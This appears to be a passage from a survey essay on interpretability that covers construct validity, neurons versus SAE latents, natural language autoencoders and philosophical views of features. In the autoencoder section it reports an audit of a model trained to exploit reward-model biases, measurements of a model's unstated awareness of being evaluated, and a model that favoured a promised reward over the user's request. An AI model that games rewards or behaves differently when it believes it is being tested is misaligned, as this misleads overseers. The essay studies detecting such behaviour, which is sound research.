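Interpretability researchers have some advantages over physicists. When Fahrenheit mixed liquids at different temperatures, the vessel's own temperature affected the result. According to NYU's notes, Chang suggests bringing the vessel to the mixture's temperature and repeating the experiment until the error is small enough. Reading an activation, by contrast, doesn't disturb the network. Researchers can also rerun the same text, change any single number and make a randomised copy for comparison. A saved copy of a model has fixed weights, which addresses Perrier's worry that AI systems change over time in ways that make repeated measurements unreliable.

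Exact repetition is weaker evidence for a latent than for a physical instrument, though. Isaac's two marks of success are convergence and precision, which means getting the same result on repeated measurement. Precision is hard to achieve with a thermometer because so many things can disturb it, so achieving it is evidence about the world. A latent gives the same value for the same activation because the computer repeats the same arithmetic. A random direction is equally precise, so the absence of reading errors doesn't show that a direction is worth measuring.

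### Features as psychological constructs

Measuring features is more like measuring reasoning ability than measuring temperature. Nobody can observe reasoning ability apart from what people do, and it has no unit comparable to the degree. Psychologists call it a construct, a theoretical quantity inferred from several indicators. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to measure.

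*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of construct validity. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of expected relations among constructs and observations. On their account, a test is valid if its results fit this network. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane hold that validity depends on whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from the scores. Denny Borsboom's stricter account requires that the construct exist and that differences in it cause differences in the scores.

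Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models' abilities because it doesn't assume that reasoning exists inside the model as a single attribute. Interpretability research could in principle supply the evidence Borsboom asks for, but Freiesleben thinks it has mostly done so for narrow things, such as particular places, objects and arithmetic. A bridge feature is therefore a better candidate for Borsboom's account than a reasoning feature. Even a bridge feature, though, automatically satisfies only half of that account. The encoder computes a latent's value from the activations, so differences in the activations certainly cause differences in the value, but it remains open whether those activations share one property that deserves the feature's name.

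Cronbach and Meehl's account also provides a reply to Bridgman that doesn't require a perfect instrument. Hempel compared scientific concepts to knots in a net, joined by threads that stand for laws. On this view, a retrained SAE could be a new way to find the same feature, as long as enough of the laws connecting it to other concepts are the same. The table applies this to the claim that Claude 3 Sonnet has a Golden Gate Bridge feature, using predictions adapted from *Case Study* and the findings of Templeton and colleagues.

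| Prediction | Result | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The latent is active on texts about the bridge | Yes, at its strongest values | Low, because such texts supplied the label |
| It responds to other languages and to pictures | Yes | High, especially for pictures, since the SAE was trained only on text |
| It is inactive on similar things | Partly: it responds weakly to other landmarks and bridges | Moderate, and it counts against a narrow label |
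| Other dictionaries have the same latent | A smaller one has a latent for tourist attractions instead | Moderate, and it counts against a fixed unit |
| Raising the latent brings the bridge into the output | Yes, at ten times its highest observed value | Moderate, because the value is far outside the natural range |

The first two rows concern convergence, or whether different signs of the bridge lead to the same latent. The third concerns discrimination, or whether the latent stays inactive when something similar is present instead. The evidence for convergence is stronger. It supports the claim that the model has some internal state connected with the bridge, but it doesn't show that this latent is the right unit, since a San Francisco latent might also respond to pictures of the bridge and make the model mention it.

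Borsboom, objecting to Cronbach and Meehl, doubts that a web of relations can pick out many psychological terms unambiguously. Latents face the same problem, since several could easily fit a web of five relations. Freiesleben replies that researchers can add many more relations for a language model, because they can test the same model as often as they like. For the Golden Gate Bridge, they could run every available dictionary on texts about Alcatraz, other red bridges and San Francisco without the bridge, and then edit each candidate latent within its natural range.

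Testing a latent labelled "deception" would mean checking that it is active on lies but not on sarcasm, fiction or hypothetical examples, which can all contain false statements without intent to deceive. According to *Case Study*, researchers rarely run such tests, so even a latent that responds to every lie in a dataset might be detecting false statements or formal language instead.

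## Neurons and single-activation descriptions as alternatives

Much of the doubt about features comes from the dictionary, because researchers choose its size, seed and loss. In 2026 several groups tried to do without one. Some returned to neurons, which are already part of the network. A group at Anthropic trained language models to describe single activations in ordinary English, with no fixed list of features.

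### What fixes a neuron

A neuron has an identity of its own because an MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons receive the values (1, −1), a ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by a quarter turn, to (1, 1), the ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating the pair therefore changes what the layer computes, which is why the MLP, unlike the residual stream, has a privileged basis.

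A little freedom remains. One can renumber the neurons, or multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by five and divide its outgoing weights by five, without affecting the output. Many current models use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which a neuron multiplies two readings of its input *x*:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x).$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and *g* and *u* are the neuron's two weight vectors. The activation *a* can be strongly positive or negative, and researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles. Reversing the signs of *u* and the neuron's output weights together would swap the poles without changing the network's behaviour, so which pole counts as positive is a convention, though the division into two poles is not.

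Whatever activates a neuron, it adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat it as a steering vector that the context switches on. If $w_j$ is the vector for neuron *j*, the MLP's step becomes (leaving out offsets)

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \sum_j a_j w_j .$$

An MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. An SAE's decoder computes a sum of the same form, but its result is only approximate, and its vectors are not the ones the network learned in its own training. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the same neuron for everyone who downloads the model, whatever seed, dictionary size or penalty they choose for an SAE.

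The sum covers what the MLPs write to the stream but not what attention writes. It can have thousands of terms per layer, far too many to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that most of these terms matter little. Neurons were as sparse a basis as SAEs, and circuits needed only about 100 neurons. But a privileged basis does not guarantee that any neuron does something a person would recognise, and for years the evidence suggested that few did.

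### Neurons that became readable

Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer model in 2023, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project in the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that both figures misled the field.

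Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles do mainly one job, though many also respond to a few related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The 2023 figures came from other models, cruder tools and different scoring rules, so the rise does not measure a change in neurons alone. The tools used may partly explain both the earlier low scores and the recent high ones.

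Cammarata admits that the 90% depends on thresholds, such as how far down a neuron's range to look. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Another threshold is what to count as one job, for instance whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two. The audit tool also made mistakes. It used only the preceding text, so it listed some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated when the neuron was anticipating the word "boat".

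Cammarata thinks the exact number matters little, and kept one in the essay because early reviewers felt unanchored without it. That may be right for someone trying to understand a particular network. But whether jobs are types depends largely on what counts as one thing, so a count that takes this for granted cannot settle whether they are.

The retrained image models allow a more controlled comparison. InceptionV1, an early subject of interpretability research, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret, though a small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several neurons for particular kinds.

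This resembles feature splitting, but the number of car neurons is a fact about the network, whose later layers must compute with the ones it has. The number of San Francisco latents reveals little about Claude because it depends on the dictionary size researchers choose. This difference matters for whether features are determinate types.

Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article on the essay, describes a harsher test in which Cammarata cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten neurons were interpretable but broader than the originals. One detected curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. This counts against the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated features together. However, Elhage and colleagues' small networks packed features together only when the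 features were rare, and curves are common in photographs, so this layer may not have been the hardest test of that idea.

### The car circuit and recursive generalisation

One circuit did much to persuade researchers of superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Leiphone, new experiments showed that the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, whether dogs or cars.

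The old and new readings fit many of the same activations. We can tell them apart by how the rest of the network uses the neurons, the same kind of evidence that distinguished the two networks in the four-object example.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops offshoots during training, which can develop offshoots of their own. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture if we examine it only at the end of training.

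If neurons grow this way, history partly unites a neuron's instances. "Iy" resembles "diy", and "diy" means "do it yourself", but "iy" and "do it yourself" are connected only through "diy". The word "doubt" likewise stayed one word when its spelling changed. A history can make the neuron one thing without giving its instances the resemblance that Lewis required of a natural property.

A plausible path constructed after the fact between the topics a finished neuron responds to is also weak evidence, because one can connect almost any two topics with enough steps. Cammarata's case is stronger because it rests on neurons followed through training, including the least legible ones in a retrained InceptionV1. A stricter test would be to predict a neuron's next offshoot before it appears.

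### Modes, predictions and outputs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studies the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of the model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons' activations in every run, the model's loss on text rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or, at the negative pole, below the 3rd.

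They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later neurons it affected, and grouped cases with similar causes and effects into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one mode that accounted for the great majority of the effect. One neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Some neurons were still polysemantic under this analysis.

A mode is a class of one neuron's activations that have similar causes and effects among other neurons. Modes avoid the circularity of defining features by other features, because neurons can be identified from the architecture independently of what they do. Someone still has to decide how similar the causes and effects must be. The type is then a neuron in one of its modes, rather than the whole neuron.

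Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested them in three ways:

- A judge with the description predicted whether the neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- Values simulated from the description, in the range of strong activations, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- Texts written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

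The last result is the most impressive, because new texts push a neuron past its observed range without any editing of activations. The 95% figure is less informative, since random text is an easy comparison. Passages about Utah would be a harder test for a Colorado neuron.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used the J-lens to study what neurons add to the residual stream. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J-lens as a way to see which concepts a model is representing partway through its layers. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

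Their example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the Llama model. It adds "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active does not mention the name. The neuron has two unrelated functions if we classify it by the texts that activate it, but only one if we classify it by what it contributes.

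Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. This bears on whether one vector in two layers is the same feature. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually took changes to many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. A feature for a whole fact would therefore be a pattern across neurons, much as grammatical number was a joint state of many latents in Che and Li's experiment.

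### The component and its job

A neuron is a determinate component of the network because of the architecture. This was already true in 2023, when almost nobody could explain what neurons did. The claim that a neuron's role is a determinate type is separate, and the evidence for it is much newer.

Leiphone reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cat faces and car fronts detects V shapes, including foxes' faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat, with round things at its negative pole. The neuron's weights stayed the same, and only the account of its job changed. Perhaps its job was always to detect V shapes and earlier tools missed this. The neuron's fixed position in the network doesn't show that, because the position would be just as fixed if the neuron were an arbitrary mixture.

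The result about outputs also arises partly because a neuron has only one output vector, so it adds the same thing every time, apart from sign and strength. Classifying neurons by their outputs therefore tends to make them look more unified than classifying them by the texts that activate them. The 1% figure is still informative, because a single vector could have encoded two unrelated concepts but seldom did.

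A neuron's identity also doesn't carry over to another network. If someone retrains the Llama model from a different seed, we have no reason to expect neuron 2760 in layer 28 to have anything to do with "John". Neurons are much easier than latents to identify after fine-tuning, because researchers can compare each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning and need no matching threshold. In one case study, Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining.

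### Objections to the neuron studies

A neuron's apparent function can depend on the texts used to study it, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a similar worry about Goodfire's results and suggests trying them on gibberish, tokens that cause glitches, system prompts, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post also suggests testing whether an explanation of the neurons predicts behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A function that holds for ordinary web text but fails on gibberish would be a little like "grue".

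A neuron may also have a simple but unfamiliar function. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. To a researcher who has not studied thermodynamics, the examples that activate it would look unrelated. Tigges and colleagues note that whether a neuron looks polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept. These points are reasons not to call a neuron polysemantic too quickly, but they also make it harder to refute the claim that nearly all neurons have one function.

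The sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose, as it did in every family of dense models (those without a router).

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
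|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers imply that a full account of one token in a large model would mention hundreds of thousands of neurons, though not that any neuron lacks a clear function. Researchers will want to group that many neurons, which requires classes again. But Arora and colleagues found that a circuit for one behaviour can be far smaller than such an account.

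inneratom-ai also found that the neurons in experts look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. If an expert receives nothing but computer code, its neurons have no need to tell code from prose. The class "variable names in code" would then belong to the router and the neuron together. In two models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The post does not test Goodfire's model in this way, and its planned check of the 90% figure is still to come.

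Researchers also disagree about superposition itself. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the view that each neuron's activation contributes to several features, depending on the context. They add that weights would be hard to interpret even if every unit had one clear meaning. Units interact through the narrow residual stream, so two units that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Such a weight suggests a role that the network does not use, so researchers can't infer a neuron's function from its weights alone.

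Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes a division that could reconcile some of these findings. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the stream, which needs compression much more, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Each neuron might then have a clear role even though the vectors that neurons write overlap. The Golden Gate Bridge latent is a direction in the stream, so even if every neuron had a perfectly clear role, that would not directly show whether the latent is a type.

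### Describing one activation in words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without a list of units. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two modules, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in the place of a token's embedding and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation. If *h* is the activation and *z* the explanation, training minimises the average squared error

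$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The text does the work that the latent values do in an SAE.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations more likely if they lead to a smaller reconstruction error. The reconstruction loss does not reward true or readable text, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore gave both modules a warm start by training them on pairs of activations and text summaries, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from text snippets. A further penalty kept the verbaliser from drifting too far.

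After the warm start, the NLAs typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. Summaries by a model that had seen the text but not the activation were thus enough to reach a good part of the final score. An accurate explanation may describe the text more than anything specific to how the network represents it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two modules had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced reconstruction only slightly, so the ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information. They also found many false claims in the explanations. One explanation, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and true claims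 were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens.

Editing an explanation tests it causally. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", reconstructed an activation from each version of the explanation, and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but it worked only about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, without extra steering, did not change the rhyme.

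That edit might simply have promoted the words it contained. In another experiment, the system prompt promised a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. This is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model used, although the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt.

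### Whether the words bring types back

An explanation of a single activation still relies on types, because words are types, even though it seems to suit anyone who thinks that only instances are real. The word "rabbit" can occur in explanations of thousands of activations, and saying that two activations both involve a rabbit puts them in one class. It is again unclear whether that class comes from the network or from English.

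An SAE latent adds the same vector, up to scale, whenever it is active. The NLA does not assign "rabbit" its own direction, because the reconstructor takes the whole text as input and the word's effect can depend on every other word. Researchers could replace "rabbit" with "mouse" in many unrelated explanations and compare the resulting changes in the reconstructed vectors. If these changes were nearly parallel, and each had the expected effect on the model, researchers would have found something much like a linear feature. If the changes pointed in many directions, the explanations might have only the word in common.

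An activation also does not determine a single explanation. The verbaliser samples its words at random, so it can describe the same activation in different ways, and paraphrases work nearly as well as the original descriptions. At best, the method identifies an explanation up to sameness of meaning, which is harder to define than the order and scale of latents.

The list format also came from the researchers, whose warm-start prompt asked Claude for the four or five most important features for predicting the next text, each in about 5–15 words. They acknowledge that this introduced unknown biases, and the style of the summaries persisted through training. An explanation that lists a few features is therefore weak evidence that the activation itself divides into a few parts.

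The lack of a fixed vocabulary has an advantage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a model that its developers had trained to exploit known biases of a reward model (the system that scores answers in training). An SAE had latents for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model bias. The NLA named the bias, although its training texts did not mention it. But its modules began as copies of the altered model, so their weights already contained the relevant knowledge. The verbaliser might therefore have inferred the bias from a hint in the activation, and the method can't show which part of an activation led to a claim.

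Researchers still sort descriptions of single activations into classes when they want to count something. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured unstated evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 by taking explanations at 50 random tokens of each response. A grader decided which explanations showed awareness of an evaluation, and a response counted as aware if at least one did. It was hard to separate explanations that referred to a test from those that only described a test-like task. Membership in the class therefore depends partly on the grader's judgment, and the researchers call the threshold of one in 50 arbitrary.

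Even so, the measured rate changed when the researchers altered the activations or the prompts, as it should if the class exists in the network. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the rate, and steering it away lowered it. Making the prompts more realistic left the rate equal or lower in all eleven evaluations, though several differences were small enough to be noise. The rate does not measure the model's degree of belief.

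## Realist, structuralist and pragmatist views of features

Two researchers can agree about every experiment described so far and still disagree about what a feature is. One may think the network really has a bridge feature, while the other thinks "bridge feature" is a convenient summary of many activations. Philosophers of science have long had similar arguments about atoms and species, and interpretability researchers have begun to borrow their positions.

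### Realism

A realist about features holds that a network computes with particular variables and that a good enough method would recover them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a view of this kind. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A network that succeeds on new inputs has learned regularities from its training data, and not only the examples.
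2. It applies those regularities in intermediate steps, computing with representations that it formed in training.
3. These steps cause the output, so an explanation of the output either matches them or fails to.
4. There is therefore a fact about which variables the network uses, and researchers can try to recover them.

They call the network's own sequence of steps its ur-explanation. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer also closely match the network's. For example, a table of sums and the method of carrying digits give the same answers, but only the carrying method would be explanatorily faithful to a network that carries digits.

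Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use three conditions from the philosopher Harding to decide when an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and researchers must be able to make the network misrepresent an input by transferring the information from another run. The agreement latents in Pythia-70M do well on all three conditions.

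Realism comes in different strengths. Smith's essay on the strong feature hypothesis separates three claims that researchers often run together.

| Claim | What it says |
|---|---|
| Weak linear representation hypothesis | Networks represent many of their variables as directions |
| Strong linear representation hypothesis | Networks represent all of their variables as directions |
| Monosemanticity assumption | Each direction has one simple meaning that a person could understand in isolation |

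The strong feature hypothesis combines the last two claims. If it were true, someone could check a model's safety by reading a complete list of labelled directions. The weak feature hypothesis needs only the first claim, which Smith considers well supported.

Smith argues against the strong feature hypothesis with the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If it chooses a move because of a search 200 moves deep, the reason for that choice may not be represented in any activation, in which case a complete list of the program's features would omit it. This is a problem for the strong feature hypothesis but hardly for realism in general, since the search is also a fact about the program. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not commit to linear features at all.

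Realism about one network's features also doesn't entail any view about other networks. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* distinguishes the strong claim that all models must converge on the same fundamental primitives from the weak claim that models find similar features when their task, data and architecture are similar. A realist can reject both claims and still think that Claude 3 Sonnet has a determinate set of variables.

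The most serious objection is that several sets of variables can match the same steps. In the four-object example, the dictionary of colours and shapes and the dictionary of objects both reconstruct every activation exactly, so both are perfectly faithful at that layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves concede that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals. For example, anyone who uses an SAE has already assumed features are sparse and linear, and someone who wants a safety guarantee needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer the model.

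A realist can reply that choosing a description does not change the network. People with different purposes may need different descriptions of it, and each description can be wrong. Later layers also provide evidence that the activations alone do not. If a later neuron responds to everything blue, the object dictionary can still describe it accurately, as a neuron that responds to blue squares and blue circles, but the description is longer.

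The realist can reject the longer description only by preferring simpler explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this preference as legitimate but points out that it does not always select a single explanation. Even when researchers keep only the smallest faithful circuits, many incompatible ones can remain. In one of the paper's examples, a symmetry of the model maps two minimal explanations onto each other, so no preference that respects the symmetry can favor either one.

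### Structuralism

A structuralist would say that the two mirror-image explanations were never rivals. What matters is what they have in common:

1. No available experiment can distinguish the members of a class of equivalent descriptions.
2. The members differ in their individual latents but share certain relations.
3. The evidence therefore supports the shared relations and not any one member's latents.
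4. What we know about the network is its structure, meaning the relations that survive every permitted change of description.

Joshi and colleagues defend a view close to this. They trace it to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who argued that equations often survive a scientific revolution even when scientists abandon the entities the equations were thought to describe. They compare latents to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry without either being the true one.

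They present identifiability as a theory of what we can recover, and do not make the stronger claim that nothing exists beyond the structure of relations. Their weaker claim is compatible with a network that has determinate features nobody can single out.

The relations that survive depend on what an investigator can do. Joshi and colleagues describe this using the psychologist James Gibson's concept of an affordance, an action that something makes possible for a particular agent. A staircase affords climbing to an adult but not to a baby, so the affordance depends on both the staircase and the person.

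The example of the two iron filings shows how this applies to evidence. An investigator without a magnet has to put both filings in one class. Similarly, an SAE trained on stored activations cannot separate cases that only an interchange intervention would distinguish.

How much structure a researcher needs also varies with the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest the following minimum requirements.

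| Task | What the evidence has to fix |
|---|---|
| Sorting activations into two classes | The activations up to an affine change, which keeps any flat boundary between the classes |
| Steering | The subspace that belongs to a concept |
| Editing a piece of knowledge | Each individual element |

Disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds matters less for some purposes than for others. If every run finds the same plane but divides it into different features, the plane may be enough for steering, but not for editing one fact without changing neighbouring ones.

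One objection to structuralism is that its claims are trivial. Under a complicated enough mapping between a network's states and an algorithm's, any network can be said to implement any algorithm, so finding a structure in a network would mean very little. The philosopher Raphaël Millière gives two replies from work on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Researchers can allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones, and can require the algorithm to predict how the network responds to new interventions and unfamiliar inputs.

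The choice of permitted mappings still needs to be justified. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formal criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent and proves that the similarity of two networks' representations can help describe this equivalence. The architecture suggests one justification, since it permits rotations of the residual stream but not of an MLP's neurons. This favors the realist, because the network's own operations determine which changes of description are harmless.

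### Constructive empiricism and pragmatism

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable. Scientists can accept such a theory and work with it without believing what it says about things no one can observe. Joshi and colleagues describe how this view, called constructive empiricism, would treat an SAE:

1. Researchers want to predict and control what a model does.
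2. A dictionary can help them do so even if its latents are not the network's own variables.
3. Its success is therefore not a sufficient reason to believe that they are.
4. Researchers can use the dictionary and remain agnostic about the latents.

This agnostic view was developed for unobservable entities such as electrons, and it fits neural networks awkwardly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists posited to explain their observations. But anyone with a network's weights can read every number in its activations. The only remaining question is whether those numbers belong together in the way the dictionary groups them, and interventions can test that.

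Pragmatists are less interested in what to believe. For William James and John Dewey, the meaning of an idea lay in the difference it makes in practice, so two theories that support the same predictions and interventions are equivalent for every purpose that matters. In interpretability, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge their methods by success on proxy tasks, chosen so that success would bring a larger goal closer. Williams and colleagues similarly think that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and not by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure. The pragmatist argument is this:

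1. Researchers explain networks for different purposes.
2. Different purposes call for different units, such as neurons, latents or whole circuits.
3. There is no standard for the best units apart from some purpose.
4. To call a feature real is therefore to say, at most, that it serves a purpose well.

*Dead Salmons* adds some discipline to this. It treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that answers questions about the network. A researcher chooses a distribution μ of questions, a class *E* of admissible explanations and a measure *D* of how wrong an answer is. If $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer to question *q* and $S_e(q)$ is the answer from explanation *e*, the expected error is

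$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q))\big] .$$

According to the paper, no single explanation of a network is correct for all purposes, but once these three choices are made, the best explanation is an objective matter, though there may be more than one.

Suppose a neuron fires on a blue square but not on a red one. Two possible explanations are that it fires for blue things and that it fires only for blue squares. If the questions cover only these two pictures, both explanations have an error of zero. Adding a blue circle as a third, equally likely question gives one of them an error of 1/3. Leaving out the circle could not make the answer more definite, because removing questions never reduces the number of explanations that answer them all perfectly.

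Joshi and colleagues raise the main objection to a purely pragmatic approach, which is that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that also holds outside the task. They cite SAE-based probes that failed when the data changed, and edits to a model's knowledge that disappeared when the question was rephrased. A pragmatist who considers only the proxy task can't explain these failures or predict when they will happen.

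The obvious reply is to include the new conditions in the task. *Dead Salmons* does this by calling for comparisons with random networks, estimates of uncertainty and a statement of scope. These are needed because a purely practical benchmark can also reward a spurious explanation. The paper does not reject realism. A realist who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, and whether such evidence exists is a question of identifiability that the pragmatist also has to answer. For everyday use, Barez and colleagues similarly advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features.

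### Real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to find a position between treating beliefs as things in the head and treating them as fictions. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) starts with six pictures made of black and white dots, all showing the same stripes with different amounts of noise. He argues that a picture contains a pattern if there is a shorter way to send it to someone than sending every dot, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern.

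Suppose a picture has 900 dots, so that sending them one by one takes 900 bits. The sender could describe the stripes in a few bits and then list the dots that break the pattern. If a fraction *p* of the dots are wrong at random, the list takes about

$$900\,\big[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big]\ \text{bits}.$$

This is 422 bits with 10% noise, 730 with 25%, and 900 with 50%, at which point the pattern is gone. A real pattern can therefore have many exceptions, which is consistent with a latent missing some of its instances.

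Applied to features, the argument is:

1. A pattern exists if some description of the data is shorter than a full list and supports prediction.
2. Some descriptions in terms of features do this for a network's activations and behaviour.
3. Those features exist as patterns, even if no single component corresponds to them.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that the grammatical concepts "subject" and "agreement" are real patterns because they summarise and predict the behaviour of both people and language models much more efficiently than a list of neural activity would.

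Compression can also break ties between dictionaries. With two colours and two shapes, a dictionary of properties and a dictionary of objects each need four latents, and identifying an object takes two bits with either. With ten colours and ten shapes, identifying an object takes 6.6 bits with either dictionary, but the properties need only 20 latents while the objects need 100, so the total description is shorter with properties. An SAE's sparsity penalty can favour the objects, because it counts the latent values in each activation, not the size of the dictionary.

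Several philosophers have objected that the criterion is too permissive. One can usually describe the same data with a simple pattern and a lot of noise or with a complicated pattern and less noise, and both descriptions may be shorter than a full list of the data. Dennett accepted that two observers could find different patterns in the same data without either being mistaken. This is reasonable for beliefs, but it does not give features fixed identity conditions.

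Compression alone is also not enough for understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original and usually harder to follow. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls compression necessary but insufficient, because a short description may capture patterns that occur by chance in one training sample. On this account, understanding also requires regularities that persist in other data from the same source and under relevant changes.

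In a commentary printed with Futrell and Mahowald's article, Millière proposes treating algorithms as a special class of real patterns. Many stable statistical regularities count as real patterns, but a grammar is traditionally a hypothesis about an algorithm, which builds and transforms representations step by step. Interchange interventions can test whether a model implements a proposed algorithm by checking whether the output changes exactly as the algorithm predicts across many sentences and sites.

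Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, welcome such tests but expect less tidy results. They point out that a brain is also a distributed system whose computations are often approximate, so if linguistic competence required a circuit that implements a rule exactly, people would lack it too. They also warn that an overly flexible method can find structure that is not there.

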